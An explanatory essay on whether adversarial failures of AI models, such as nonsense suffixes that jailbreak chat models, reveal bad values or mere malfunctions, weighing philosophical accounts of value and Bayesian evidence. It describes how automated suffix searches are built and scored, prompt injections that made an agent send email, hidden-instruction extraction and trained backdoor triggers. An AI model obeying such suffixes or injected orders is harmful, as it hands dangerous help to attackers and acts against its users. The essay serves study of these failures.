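# Adversarial failures as evidence about an AI model's values

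## How meaningless inputs make models fail

An adversarial input is one chosen, usually by automated search, to make an AI model fail. Some adversarial inputs look like nonsense to people. For example, a chat model that normally refuses to explain how to hotwire a car may explain it if a user adds a string of unrelated words and fragments to the end of the request. The computer scientist Zico Kolter showed this live on ChatGPT in a recorded talk, *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). ChatGPT refused the plain request. With the string added, it wrote a tutorial, warned that hotwiring is illegal, and gave part of the string as the author's name. Kolter told the audience beforehand that the trick worked about half the time. This is case A, the first of four cases discussed below.

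A failure of this kind can be read as evidence about the model's values or as a malfunction. "Value" here means whatever steers a system's choices toward some outcomes over others across many situations. On the value reading, perhaps the model was ready to help with car theft all along, and safety training only hid this. On the malfunction reading, the string broke or bypassed a mechanism, so the failure is not evidence about the model's values. The difference matters to anyone deciding whether to release a model, because developers can repair a broken mechanism or put filters around it, whereas a bad value could affect the model's behaviour with no attacker present.

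### The discovery in image classifiers

Adversarial inputs first drew wide attention in programs that label pictures. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took pictures that a neural network labelled correctly and looked for the smallest change that would make it give a wrong label of their choosing. For a picture *x*, a classifier *f* and a wrong label *l*, they sought the change *r* that

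minimises ‖*r*‖₂ subject to *f*(*x* + *r*) = *l*,

with every pixel still inside its allowed range. An exact solution is hard to compute, so they used a standard optimisation routine to approximate one. The changes it found were so small that people could hardly see them. In one set of examples the network labelled every altered photograph an ostrich, whatever the photograph showed.

Random noise has no comparable effect. When noise made images of handwritten digits hardly readable, about half were still labelled correctly. Changes found by search, at roughly a sixteenth of that strength, brought accuracy to zero. Digits altered to defeat one network also caused a smaller one to mislabel about 20% of them, while stronger random noise caused it no errors. Some altered images fooled a second network even when the two had been trained on entirely different images, so the weakness could not be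 an accident of one network's training.

Szegedy and colleagues wrote that neural networks have "blind spots". *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) said the results suggested that classifiers with excellent test scores were not learning the concepts that determine the right label, and noted that much simpler linear classifiers had the same problem. According to a later theory, the networks do learn patterns that predict the right answer, but adversarial changes exploit non-robust features, which are predictive patterns that a tiny change to the input can reverse.

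Ten years of work on defences did not remove the problem. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, reports that the best accuracy then achieved on a standard collection of photographs was 91.0%. With a leading defence, guaranteed accuracy was only 54.6% when an attacker could make changes too small to see. Superhuman programs were vulnerable too. FAR.AI researchers trained an opponent that beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program, in 97% of games. Training the opponent took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

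### Where a refusal comes from

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, developers train it to predict the next token across roughly ten trillion tokens of text, by Kolter's estimate. That text includes hostile and dangerous material, which the model also learns. Developers then train the model further on a smaller, selected set of instructions with good responses, human judgements about which replies are better, and examples of harmful requests being refused. The model generalises from these examples and learns to refuse harmful requests that were not in its training. This works well in ordinary use, but Kolter objects that it erases none of the dangerous knowledge, which developers have only "plastered over".

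Pretraining text comes from every kind of writer, so a model that predicts it well also has to track what kind of writer it is dealing with. The character a language model is producing at a given moment is its persona. The polite assistant that declines to help with a bomb is one persona, and the same model can produce others. In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, FAR.AI's chief executive Adam Gleave argues that a model has too few parameters to memorise its training text, so it must learn a compact model of who is writing. In Gleave's view, getting it to write as someone who always says yes is a jailbreak, meaning an input that gets a model to do what its safety training taught it to refuse. If that is right, a jailbreak may change which character the model is producing, which makes it unclear whose values the output reflects.

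### The search for an adversarial suffix

Automated attacks succeeded on images earlier than on text, because a search can adjust pixels gradually but can only replace one token with another. Researchers trying to break safety-trained language models with automated search had mostly reported failure until *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang et al., 2023) introduced a method that worked. The method produces an adversarial suffix, a meaningless string that the attacker adds to the end of a request.

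The search begins with a harmful request followed by a suffix of filler tokens, which the search can change. The attacker picks a target opening for the reply, in which the model agrees to help and restates the request. The target includes the restatement because a search for agreement alone could succeed with a suffix that merely changed the subject.

Next comes a score. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the attacker can calculate how probable the model makes the target opening. For a request *q*, a suffix *s* and a target opening made of tokens *t*₁ to *t*ₙ, the score is

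*L*(*s*) = −Σᵢ log *p*(*t*ᵢ | *q*, *s*, *t*₁, …, *t*ᵢ₋₁).

A low *L* means that the model is likely to begin by agreeing. To lower it, the search computes gradients, which estimate how *L* would change if one token in the suffix were replaced by another. These estimates are unreliable because they hold only for small changes, and swapping a token is a large one. The search therefore uses them only to shortlist promising swaps. It tries a sample of these on the model, keeps the swap that lowers *L* the most, and repeats this for hundreds of rounds. To find one suffix that works widely, it adds up *L* over many harmful requests and more than one model.

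The score covers only the opening of the reply, so it doesn't directly reward harmful content. The model writes the rest itself, giving instructions that fit whichever request came before the suffix. Someone who favours the value reading could cite this as evidence, since the suffix secures only the agreement and the substance comes from the model. But a system trained to continue text will tend to follow an agreement with whatever usually follows one, even if it has no wish to do harm. Zou and colleagues describe the target opening as switching the model into a kind of "mode", which leaves open which reading is right until someone examines what the suffix changes inside the model.

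A single suffix made Vicuna-7B, a small open model, comply with 98% of harmful requests that the search had not used, and Llama-2-7B-Chat with 84%. Suffixes found on small open models also worked on commercial systems whose internals the team could not inspect. On 388 harmful requests, at least one of several suffixes worked 86.6% of the time for GPT-3.5, 46.9% for GPT-4 and 2.1% for Claude 2. Without a suffix, the same requests succeeded 1.8%, 8.0% and 0% of the time. The suffixes may have transferred partly because Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT's replies and so resembled it. Kolter thinks this cannot be the full explanation, because the suffixes also worked on other models, and suspects that similar pretraining data matters more.

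Optimized inputs vary in how meaningless they are. Some of the suffixes contained scraps of recognisable English, and in one of them the scraps came close to an instruction to begin by agreeing, which was the behaviour the search was optimizing for. The search had started from filler, and nothing in it favoured English. Other suffixes showed much less structure. The inputs that are hard to interpret are the strictly meaningless ones, which carry no message a person can read.

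### Nonsense compared with role-play and persuasion

Most jailbreaks are readable. Attackers put a request inside a story or ask the model to play a character with no rules. They claim to be licensed experts, or tell the model that the word "no" is deeply offensive in their culture. Gleave compares the most effective techniques to "social engineering a rather credulous individual", and adds that almost none of them works alone, so attackers combine them.

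Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) give examples of a readable and an unreadable attack in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*. Both are prompt injections, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads while working for somebody else. The model, Qwen3-4B, was answering a user's question about a calendar. The attacker wanted it to send an email, and it did so in both cases. One attack surrounded a plainly worded order with junk tokens found by a gradient search. The other, written by a language model, posed as an urgent directive from a security administrator.

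The two successes call for different explanations. A model that obeys a forged directive may be acting on a false belief about who is giving the orders, and its values could be exactly what its developers intended. A conscientious employee might have done the same. Junk tokens contain no argument or false claim of authority, so a reader cannot point to any false belief that they would have produced. Without that explanation, the easiest innocent one, it is harder to tell whether the failure reflects the model's values or a malfunction. In practice, the two kinds of attack mix. Gleave describes the strongest current attacks as mostly social engineering, with optimisation at the end to make the result reliable.

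The other three cases differ in what the model outputs or in how the behaviour got into the model. In case B, a nonsense string makes the model produce hostile text that nobody asked for. Zou and colleagues ran a similar test, in which they gave the model only optimized tokens and tried to make it output one exact harmful sentence. This worked for 88% of sentences on Vicuna and 57% on Llama-2. In case C, a nonsense string acts as a trigger for behaviour that somebody trained into the model earlier. In case D, a model says it prefers a noise-like image to almost anything else.

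### How exposed current models are

Nonsense suffixes have become much less effective against the leading commercial models. Hofer and colleagues found that attacks optimized on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5, and Gleave attributes the decline to differences that have grown between companies' training methods. *SALSA* (Rajput and Subramanyam, 2026) still reached 99% success on GPT-3.5-Turbo and 45% on GPT-4o by sampling many suffixes for each request, but those models are several generations old.

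Attackers who have a model's weights have an advantage, though results vary widely. *AnchorRep* (2026) reports that the original search succeeded on 77% of requests against Mistral but only 5% against Llama-3-8B. A low rate like Llama's can result from a weak search as well as a resistant model. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents rewrote the search algorithm. Their best version succeeded 80% of the time against GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open model that screens messages for harmful content, compared with 48% for the best earlier method.

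Readable attacks now cause most of the damage. FAR.AI tested four leading models with combinations of known techniques, looking for universal jailbreaks, meaning attacks that succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro that each cost under $300, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI cautioned that this did not prove the latter two safe, and AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* describes a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

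Newer models still fail occasionally. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that 2.8% of 5.7 million attempts to break a model succeeded in a public contest in November 2026. Every ranked model failed at least some of the time, with rates from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. A year earlier, the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* recorded vulnerabilities in every system the institute had tested, although the expert effort needed to find them differed fortyfold between two models released six months apart.

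Low break rates are weaker evidence about a model than they seem, because developers filter the inputs and outputs of commercial models and use monitors that read the model's reasoning. A filter can block a nonsense string before the model's own training makes any difference. A model's record on direct requests also doesn't establish how robust its refusals are. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) found in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* that this leading open-weight model complied with 0.3% of harmful requests put to it directly, but with up to 99.4% when the same short text was added to each request.

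## What would count as a value, and what as a malfunction

Adding a short text can make a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. Whether such a model values avoiding harm depends partly on what it takes to have a value. The working definition of a value as whatever steers a system's choices doesn't specify what does the steering or which situations count. Philosophers have answered these questions in several ways, mostly while writing about desire.

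A language model need not have a mind to have values in this sense. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, uses the term "quasi-desires" to discuss what a model pursues while leaving open whether it really wants anything. "Value" can be read the same way here.

### Four accounts of having a value

On a dispositional account, to value something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, quote a similar definition of desire from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. If every possible input counts equally, the model in case A was only ever disposed to refuse to explain hotwiring when certain strings were absent. Hardly anyone would have values by that standard, because almost anyone would act against their values under enough pressure. The account therefore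 has to specify which situations count. Ordinary users will almost never type a working suffix by accident, so the model still has the value if only ordinary use counts, but this becomes doubtful if attacks count too.

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, describe a less strict version, on which a system desires something if it meets enough of several conditions. These include acting to bring the thing about, believing it is good, and paying attention to information that bears on it. ChatGPT warned that hotwiring is illegal even as it wrote Kolter's tutorial, so it failed the condition about action but apparently met some of the others.

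On a representational account, a value is a state inside the system that represents outcomes and causes the system to choose some of them over others. Researchers look for such states with a probe, a simple formula that predicts something of interest from a network's internal activity. A probe can succeed by using information that the network does not use, so researchers also edit the activity and check whether behaviour changes to match. Goldstein and Levinstein describe this test on a network trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. A probe could identify what was on each square with an error rate of 1.7%, and editing the network's record of the board changed the moves the network predicted.

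Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, ran a test of this kind on preferences. They had the open model Gemma-3-27B choose between pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000 and worked out from its choices a utility μ for each task, meaning a number for how strongly the model favoured it. They then fitted a probe of the form

μ̂ = *w*ᵀ*x* + *b*,

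where *x* is the network's internal activity after it reads the task, *w* is a list of weights and *b* is a constant. The predictions correlated at 0.87 with the utilities of tasks that the probe had not seen. The weights *w* also define a direction in the space of possible activity. When the team pushed one task's activity along that direction and the other task's against it, the model's chance of choosing the boosted task went from about 1% to about 99%, depending on which way they pushed. Random directions had no effect.

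On the representational account, case A has a fairly precise meaning. If the suffix leaves the model's inner score for car theft low and the model helps anyway, the model's value is intact but has failed to guide its action. If the score rises, the suffix has changed the model's evaluation of car theft. Text alone can do that. A prompt that put Gemma in an evil persona reversed its scores, so that harmful tasks ranked above harmless ones. But that prompt was readable, and a nonsense suffix may work differently.

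Friedman and Duede doubt that probes alone can settle such questions. Their main example is the difference between believing something and merely accepting it for practical purposes, as a lawyer might accept a client's story. Both states can guide action, and a probe can fail to distinguish them. People tell them apart by changing the stakes and the evidence and watching what happens. If the same is true of desires, even someone who thinks values are inner states has to study behaviour across many situations.

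Interpretationists hold that this behaviour is all there is to explain. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) describes the view roughly as saying that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if its behaviour is well explained by supposing that it has them and is rational. For example, a desire for coffee explains why someone buys a cup far more simply than cell biology would, whereas an apple does nothing that needs to be explained by a desire. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reports that the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman apply this view to chatbots and conclude that they want to be helpful, honest and harmless, and also want to achieve whatever goal the prompt gives them.

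The interpretationist verdict on case A depends on how much behaviour one tries to explain at once. Across all of a model's conversations, a desire to help car thieves is a terrible hypothesis, because it predicts compliance in the many cases where the model refuses. Within the one conversation that contains the suffix, a desire to help this user steal a car explains the tutorial well. Goldstein and Levinstein regard such large changes in behaviour after small changes in a prompt as perhaps the most serious threat to the idea that language models have desires. The philosopher Raphaël Millière goes further and argues that current training produces only shallow dispositions. One reply Goldstein and Levinstein consider is that each session is a separate agent. Another is that a single goal, such as pleasing the user, explains all the variation. But pleasing the user doesn't explain case A very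 well, because the user wanted the tutorial just as much before adding the suffix.

On a reflective account, a system's values are what it would endorse after thought. Harry Frankfurt's unwilling addict takes a drug while wanting not to be moved by the craving for it, and many people would say that the craving doesn't express what the addict values. To apply this test to case A, we would remove the suffix, show the model the transcript and ask whether it stands by what it wrote. A safety-trained model would presumably disown the tutorial, but that would be weak evidence, since the training that taught it to refuse also taught it to disown such answers. With the suffix still in place, the model might endorse the tutorial, and a defender of the reflective account would then need some further reason to trust one answer over the other.

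Proponents of these accounts could agree on all the facts about a model and still disagree about what it values. The disagreement is clearest when an attacker gets the model to explain hotwiring, but its inner score for hotwiring stays low and it later disowns what it wrote. On the representational and reflective accounts, the model still values avoiding harm. On a dispositional account that includes behavior under attack, it values avoiding harm only under certain conditions. An interpretationist who treats each conversation as a separate agent could say that the agent in this one wanted to help with a theft.

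### What training selected a network's parts for

A part can malfunction only if there is something it is supposed to do. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander define a part's function, roughly, as what earlier parts of its kind did that led selection to preserve them. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but natural selection preserved them because they pump, so pumping is their function. A diseased heart that cannot pump still has that function, which is why doctors can call it defective.

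Training is a kind of selection that repeatedly adjusts a single network's parameters in whatever direction improves the score. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that this is enough for theories that ground mental representation in selection. But the parts of a language model went through more than one round of selection. Pretraining selected them for prediction, and safety training then altered some of them to produce refusals. When the model in case A writes a tutorial after an agreement to provide one, the parts that continue text are doing what pretraining selected them for, while the refusal mechanism fails.

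It is also hard to say what training selected the refusals for. Frogs snap at small dark things that move past them, including pellets thrown by experimenters. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a frog's visual system has the function of detecting flies or of detecting small dark moving things, because the two usually went together where frogs evolved. In safety training, harmful requests usually go together with ordinary wording, and those examples fit "refuse harmful requests" and "refuse harmful requests in ordinary wording" equally well. The suffix makes refusal malfunction only if training selected for the first. If training selected for the second, refusal worked as selected, and the developers selected for something other than what they wanted.

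Millikan's theory allows that a sound part can fail because conditions are wrong, as healthy lungs cannot supply oxygen under water. An adversarial suffix changes none of the model's weights, and the model can go back to refusing as soon as the suffix is removed, so case A looks more like drowning than like lung disease. It is a malfunction only in the broad sense that a process didn't do its job.

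Daniel Dennett, the best-known interpretationist, explained why breakdowns matter when inferring desires from behaviour. We can predict a chess computer's moves by treating it as a rational agent that wants to win, which Dennett called taking the intentional stance, but only while the computer is working properly. If it overheats and freezes, we explain the missing move by its design or its physical state rather than by what it wanted.

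Dennett's point applies to only part of case A. The original refusal makes sense as the act of an agent that wants to avoid harm. The change of mind doesn't, because a string of unrelated fragments gives no reason for one, so that step needs a mechanistic explanation. A frozen chess computer plays no more chess, but the chat model goes on to write a competent tutorial in which each step serves the request, so beliefs and desires become useful again for explaining what it writes.

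Even a clear malfunction doesn't rule out a change in values. Beckmann and Butlin discuss Phineas Gage, a railway worker who survived an iron rod passing through his frontal lobe. Gage had been responsible and mild-mannered, but the brain damage made him impulsive and irreverent. An adversarial failure could likewise be both a malfunction and a change in values, if the suffix disabled refusal and the remaining behaviour was aimed at harm.

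Conversely, a part can work perfectly and still do harm. In case C, somebody trained the model to misbehave when its input contains a nonsense string. The training selected for this misbehaviour, so it is a malfunction only by the standards of people who wanted a safe model.

### Masked dispositions and conditional ones

A glass packed in foam won't break if someone drops it, but it is still fragile. The philosopher Mark Johnston calls this masking, because the foam masks the glass's fragility. Likewise, a model that fails to refuse a request when an adversarial suffix is added could still be disposed to refuse, with the suffix masking that disposition.

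Defenders of the value reading can use the same comparison and say that the model's readiness to help thieves is the fragile glass, safety training is the foam, and the suffix removes the foam. Another of Johnston's examples helps the other side. A gold cup isn't fragile, even if an angel has decided to shatter it the moment anyone drops it. The angel makes a sturdy cup behave like a fragile one, and a suffix might similarly draw harmful behaviour from a model that has no standing disposition toward it. The analogy doesn't show which description fits a given model.

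A disposition can be masked, or kept from showing without being removed, by something that works from within. An antidote acts inside the body after the poison has arrived, yet people still call the poison poisonous. An adversarial suffix is more like an antidote than like the foam packed around a glass. The suffix is separate from the model, as foam is from the glass, but foam absorbs the blow, whereas the harmful request reaches the model in full and the suffix works only through the model's own weights. The suffix could therefore mask a value even though it works inside the model.

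Alternatively, the value may have been conditional all along. A clerk who is honest only when the manager is watching doesn't have a general honesty that the manager's absence masks. Checking whether refusals return when the suffix is removed can't distinguish these cases, because the clerk's honesty also returns with the manager. A more useful test is whether the exceptions share something that would matter to the agent. The clerk steals whenever nobody can see, which predicts how the clerk will act in new situations. If a model helped with harmful requests whenever the input suggested that nobody was monitoring it, its refusals would look conditional in the same way. Nonsense suffixes have no such theme that a reader can see, which favours the view that they mask a general value. This argument would weaken if suffixes that look unrelated turned out to mean the same thing to the model.

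This test can fail in case C, where someone has trained a trigger into the model. The trigger may have no theme, but the model's good behaviour really does depend on the trigger being absent. An assessor therefore needs to know where an exception came from as well as what it looks like.

### People who are deceived, drugged or hypnotised

The easiest human comparison is with someone who has been deceived. A nurse who gives a patient poison because somebody swapped the labels has done something terrible despite having good values. The same excuse may apply to a model that falls for a readable jailbreak, but not to one that misbehaves in response to junk tokens.

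Drugs seem a closer analogy, because they act on people without giving them reasons. Nobody infers much about a patient's values from ravings under anaesthetic, but many suspect that a drunken insult expresses something the speaker thought all along. The difference seems to be whether the drug adds an impulse or removes an inhibition, and the two readings of case A differ in the same way. If safety training inhibits an underlying readiness to do harm, the suffix removes that inhibition, as alcohol would.

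The evidence that a hypnotist's words can bypass someone's values is poor. In 1965 the psychologists Martin Orne and Frederick Evans reported that hypnotised people would try to pick up a venomous snake and throw acid at an assistant when told to, but so would people who were only pretending to be hypnotised. They had assumed, correctly, that the experimenters would let nobody come to harm. They obeyed largely out of trust, so they are more like the deceived nurse than the patient under anaesthetic.

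A drug also changes the brain chemically, whereas a suffix enters through the same channel as any other message. Flashing lights that trigger an epileptic seizure are a closer match, because they are a meaningless stimulus that arrives through the ordinary senses. Nobody treats a seizure as evidence of a person's values, but a seizure doesn't produce orderly instructions that fit what someone just asked for. No familiar human case combines a meaningless cause with such competent behaviour, so intuitions about people are a poor guide to case A.

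### When values are their own standard

An image classifier that labels a bus an ostrich is wrong because the picture shows a bus. Values seem to have no such outside check. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, has suggested that human values may have adversarial examples, as classifiers do, and that people may behave sensibly only in a small region of possible situations. A commenter asked how a person's values could be mistaken about anything if they are the standard by which we judge everything else.

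Dai had no formal answer, but thought that our values "make sense" only in a small part of the space of possibilities and behave more or less randomly beyond it, so it would be odd to treat the random part as what someone really values and try to maximise it. The commenter objected that all basic values are arbitrary, because nothing further justifies them, and that most people would be indifferent to a truly alien choice rather than have a random preference. Dai replied that a value caused by a cosmic ray hitting the brain is more arbitrary than one that someone learned in childhood or can defend with a deep philosophical argument.

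Dai also suggested that we apply our values to our mental picture of the world, not to the world itself, and that in a strange enough situation the picture fails before the values do. An ineffective charity may succeed by fooling the part of the mind that judges how much good a donation does, even though the donor's wish to help is sound. This answers the commenter for many cases, because a picture of the world can be wrong in the ordinary way. In case D, where a model prefers a noise-like image to almost anything else, the model may be mistaking the image for something it has good reason to like.

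If the model represents the noise accurately and prefers it anyway, the preference can be a mistake only under the reflective account, where it is an error if the model would reject it after careful thought. Another participant in the discussion hoped that explicit reasoning would catch such errors in people, but Dai worried that reasoning has adversarial examples too, namely arguments that are extremely persuasive and wrong. Reflection can correct a value only if it is harder to fool than the value is, and whether this is true of current models needs to be tested.

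### The network or the persona

All of this assumes we know whose values are in question. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an account in which a model learns personas in pretraining, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, which has its own goals and values. Some people conclude that calling a network aligned is a category error. One commenter in an online debate about jailbreaks compared it to asking whether the human race is left-handed, because some personas have good values, others don't, and the network can produce both.

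A forum post, *Stop calling it “jailbreaking” ChatGPT*, uses a similar picture to argue that a jailbreak swaps one mask for another, and that neither is truer. A reader of the post accepted the premise but concluded that people should simply call the model misaligned, since a jailbreak doesn't change the underlying model and the potential for harm was there from the start. Gilg and colleagues offer some evidence against a hidden self. They looked for a set of preferences that stayed the same beneath the personas they tested, and found no clear sign of one.

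Beckmann and Butlin consider three things that could have a mind and values: the model as it runs in a single conversation, a stretch of conversation during which one persona is active, and the machinery inside the model that produces a given persona wherever it appears. Suppose a suffix replaces the Assistant with a harmful persona. If the values belong to the model throughout the conversation, a single agent changed character partway through, as Gage did, and kept its memories. If each stretch has its own values, the Assistant's values never changed and something else wrote the tutorial. If the values belong to the machinery, the harmful persona was in the model before the attack and will remain there afterwards, which is close to the value reading.

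An adversarial suffix may not replace the Assistant persona, and researchers can check this by measuring activity inside the model. ChatGPT's warning that hotwiring is illegal sounds like the Assistant. If the Assistant also wrote the hotwiring tutorial, nobody can defend its values by blaming a different character.

People who care mainly about safety reply that the whole system matters, because developers release a network, and someone hurt by its instructions is no better off because a persona other than the Assistant wrote them. This seems right about safety, but it doesn't show that the Assistant has bad values. The Assistant's good character protects people only if the network keeps producing the Assistant under attack, and a jailbreak that switches personas is direct evidence that it doesn't. Beckmann and Butlin point out that training could in principle make every other persona unreachable.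 The network would then have only one character, and asking about its values would be the same as asking about the Assistant's.

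## How much a single failure can prove

Whether one asks about the network or only about the Assistant, a failure is evidence of a bad value only if models with that value are more likely to fail in that way than models without it. The likelihood ratio measures the difference. It is the probability of an observation if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Bayes' rule uses the ratio to update a belief expressed as odds:

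odds after the observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio.

Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 20% chance that a chat model has a bad value, such as a lasting willingness to help criminals, which safety training only hides. The odds are then 20 to 80, or 0.25. The table uses illustrative probabilities to show how four observations would change the estimate. Nobody has measured the real probabilities, which would require many models whose values were already known.

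| Observation | Probability with the bad value | Probability without it | Likelihood ratio | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A search finds a working suffix | 99% | 95% | 1.04 | 21% |
| The same search finds none | 1% | 5% | 0.2 | 5% |
| The model does harm on ordinary prompts | 30% | 1% | 30 | 88% |
| The model does no harm on ordinary prompts | 70% | 99% | 0.71 | 15% |

Finding an adversarial suffix that makes a model produce harmful output raises the estimated probability that the model has the bad value only from 20% to 21%. A failure that nearly every model has is weak evidence about any one of them. Harmful output on ordinary prompts raises the estimate much more, because models without the bad value would almost never produce it, even though most models with the bad value would produce none in that test either.

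A search that found nothing would be more informative than one that succeeded, but with these numbers, searches would find nothing for only about 4% of models. If a filter blocked the suffix, that result would be about equally likely whatever the model's values were, so the estimate should hardly change.

Finding more suffixes for the same model doesn't help much either. An assessor who multiplied the odds by 1.04 for each of 100 suffixes would end up about 94% sure that the model has the bad value. This would be a mistake, because a model with one working suffix probably has many others, whatever it values.

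### Why nearly every model has such failures

The example depends heavily on the 95% figure, which would be far too high if suffixes worked only for requests that a model was already inclined to grant. In *Coercing LLMs to Do and Reveal (Almost) Anything*, Geiping, Stein and colleagues (2024) used the search method of Zou and colleagues to try to elicit outputs that nobody would attribute to a model's values. Their main target was Llama-2-7B-Chat, which its developers had trained extensively for safety.

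When researchers asked the model to repeat a 19-digit number, it refused, saying the digits were a "harmful and toxic combination". When they replaced the request with an optimized string, the probability that the model would produce the number rose from 0% to 100%. Other strings made the model return a web address the attackers had chosen, reveal its hidden instructions, or keep writing without stopping. The string that extracted the hidden instructions contained no letters.

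If an adversarial method makes Llama output a particular 19-digit number, nobody would conclude that Llama values that number. The same method also makes Llama help car thieves, so a bad value isn't needed to explain that help. Llama could still have the bad value, since the method can work whether or not it does.

Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, measured how much output an attacker can dictate. A language model converts each token into an embedding, which is a long list of numbers, before doing anything else with it. Someone who types text can choose only among the embeddings of real tokens. Fort adjusted the numbers directly, starting from random text and trying to make the model continue with a random string of tokens. An attack counted as a success only if every token matched. The longest string that succeeded half the time, *t*ₘₐₓ,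 grew in proportion to the number of embeddings under the attacker's control, *a*:

*t*ₘₐₓ = κ*a*.

In the Pythia family of open models, the number of arbitrary tokens an attacker could dictate by controlling a single embedding ranged from about 24 for the smallest model to about 128 for one with 1.4 billion parameters.

Fort also compared the attacker's input with the output it controls in bits, where one bit is the information in a yes-or-no choice. An embedding in the 1.4-billion-parameter model holds 2,048 numbers of 16 bits each, or 32,768 bits. The 128 tokens it controls carry about 2,000 bits, so the attacker needs roughly 16 bits of input for each bit of output. Across the Pythia models, the ratio stayed between about 15 and 25. Swapping real tokens gives far less control, because a token carries much less information than an embedding. On the smallest Pythia model, Fort needed about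 eight chosen tokens to control one output token.

Fort's explanation is geometric. Attackers usually control many more dimensions of the input than they need to specify the output, so almost any starting point has a nearby input that produces the output they want. If this is right, such failures come from the relative sizes of the input and output spaces and have little to do with what a model learned to pursue. But the largest model tested had 2.8 billion parameters, none was a safety-trained chat model, and Fort expected adversarial training to change the ratio. The result may matter more for case D than for case A because many models that accept images insert them as embeddings, so an attacker who can alter an image may have much finer control than one who can only choose words.

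### What the theorem of Wolf and colleagues proves

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved a theorem that people often summarise as saying that some prompt can trigger any behaviour a model has any chance of showing. The actual result is narrower. It treats a language model, before any prompt, as a mixture of two sources of text:

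*P* = α*P*₋ + (1 − α)*P*₊.

*P*₋ produces badly behaved text, *P*₊ produces well-behaved text, and α is the weight of the bad source. Every sentence has a behaviour score between −1 and +1. The theorem needs two further assumptions:

- The average score of *P*₋ stays at or below some negative number γ, whatever prompt comes first.
- Each new sentence drawn from *P*₋ favours *P*₋ over *P*₊, on average, by more than a fixed amount β. The measure is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio.

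Given these assumptions, for any small number ε there is a prompt after which the expected score of the model's next sentence is below γ + ε. A prompt of this many sentences is enough:

(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4).

The proof uses the same arithmetic as the assessor's odds. With no prompt, the odds of *P*₋ against *P*₊ are α to 1 − α. A prompt *s* multiplies them by *P*₋(*s*)/*P*₊(*s*), and each sentence taken from *P*₋ typically multiplies that ratio by *e*^β or more. A few sentences can therefore overcome tiny starting odds. Wolf and colleagues estimated that for Llama models log 1/α might lie between 18 and 30, and β between 5 and 20. If log 1/α is 20, β is 10 and ε is 0.1, three sentences are enough, even though α is only about two in a billion.

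The popular summary of Wolf and colleagues' theorem, that it applies to "any behaviour with a nonzero probability", leaves out key assumptions. A language model gives almost every string some tiny probability, so that condition rules out almost nothing. The theorem also requires the model to contain a source of bad text that stays bad after every possible prompt and remains distinguishable from the good source. Wolf and colleagues did not show that real models contain one. Since nobody knows how to extract such a component, they fine-tuned a copy of Llama-2-13B-Chat to behave badly and used it as a stand-in. About three sentences of the copy's text made the original model behave badly too, roughly as the theory predicted.

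The theorem also covers only the next sentence, so it doesn't guarantee a long harmful answer or a sustained plan. The prompts in its proof are readable samples of badly behaved text, so the theorem fits a conversation that gradually draws a model into a hostile character better than it fits case A. A nonsense suffix might also favour *P*₋ over *P*₊, but the theorem gives no reason to expect this.

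The estimates of α make it hard to identify *P*₋ with the model's hidden character, as someone who favours the value reading might. Three sentences may be able to bring *P*₋ out, but it accounts for only two parts in a billion of what the model would write unprompted, so it is hard to describe as what the model really values.

Later work by Geiping and colleagues showed that meaningless strings can also force chosen outputs, which the theorem left open. Transferred suffixes have since become less effective, which shows that a bad prompt may exist without being easy to find. For an attacker without access to the weights, 95% is now much too high an estimate of the success rate. A lower rate could make a successful attack more informative, but only if models with good values resist attacks better than models with bad ones. Better filters and training against known attacks would lower the success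 rate for both.

Researchers have also begun to measure probabilities that the theorem assumes. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) treats all possible responses to one prompt as a tree that branches at every token. The total probability of the harmful responses in any part of the tree is a lower bound on the true probability of harm. Pushing the model's internal activity in a direction associated with harm can guide the search to harmful branches quickly, and the bound still holds if this guides the search poorly.

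### How much the attacker supplied

A single failure proves little by itself, but its details can prove more, such as how much of the output the attacker had to specify. A suffix of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 is one of 32,000²⁰ possible strings, so it can carry up to log₂(32,000²⁰), or about 299, bits.

That figure is the capacity of the suffix, and an attack may need much less. A blind search that tries 256,000 random suffixes and keeps the best one uses about 18 bits of selection. Such a search will usually succeed only if at least one random suffix in every few hundred thousand works, which would mean that the model was already fairly close to complying.

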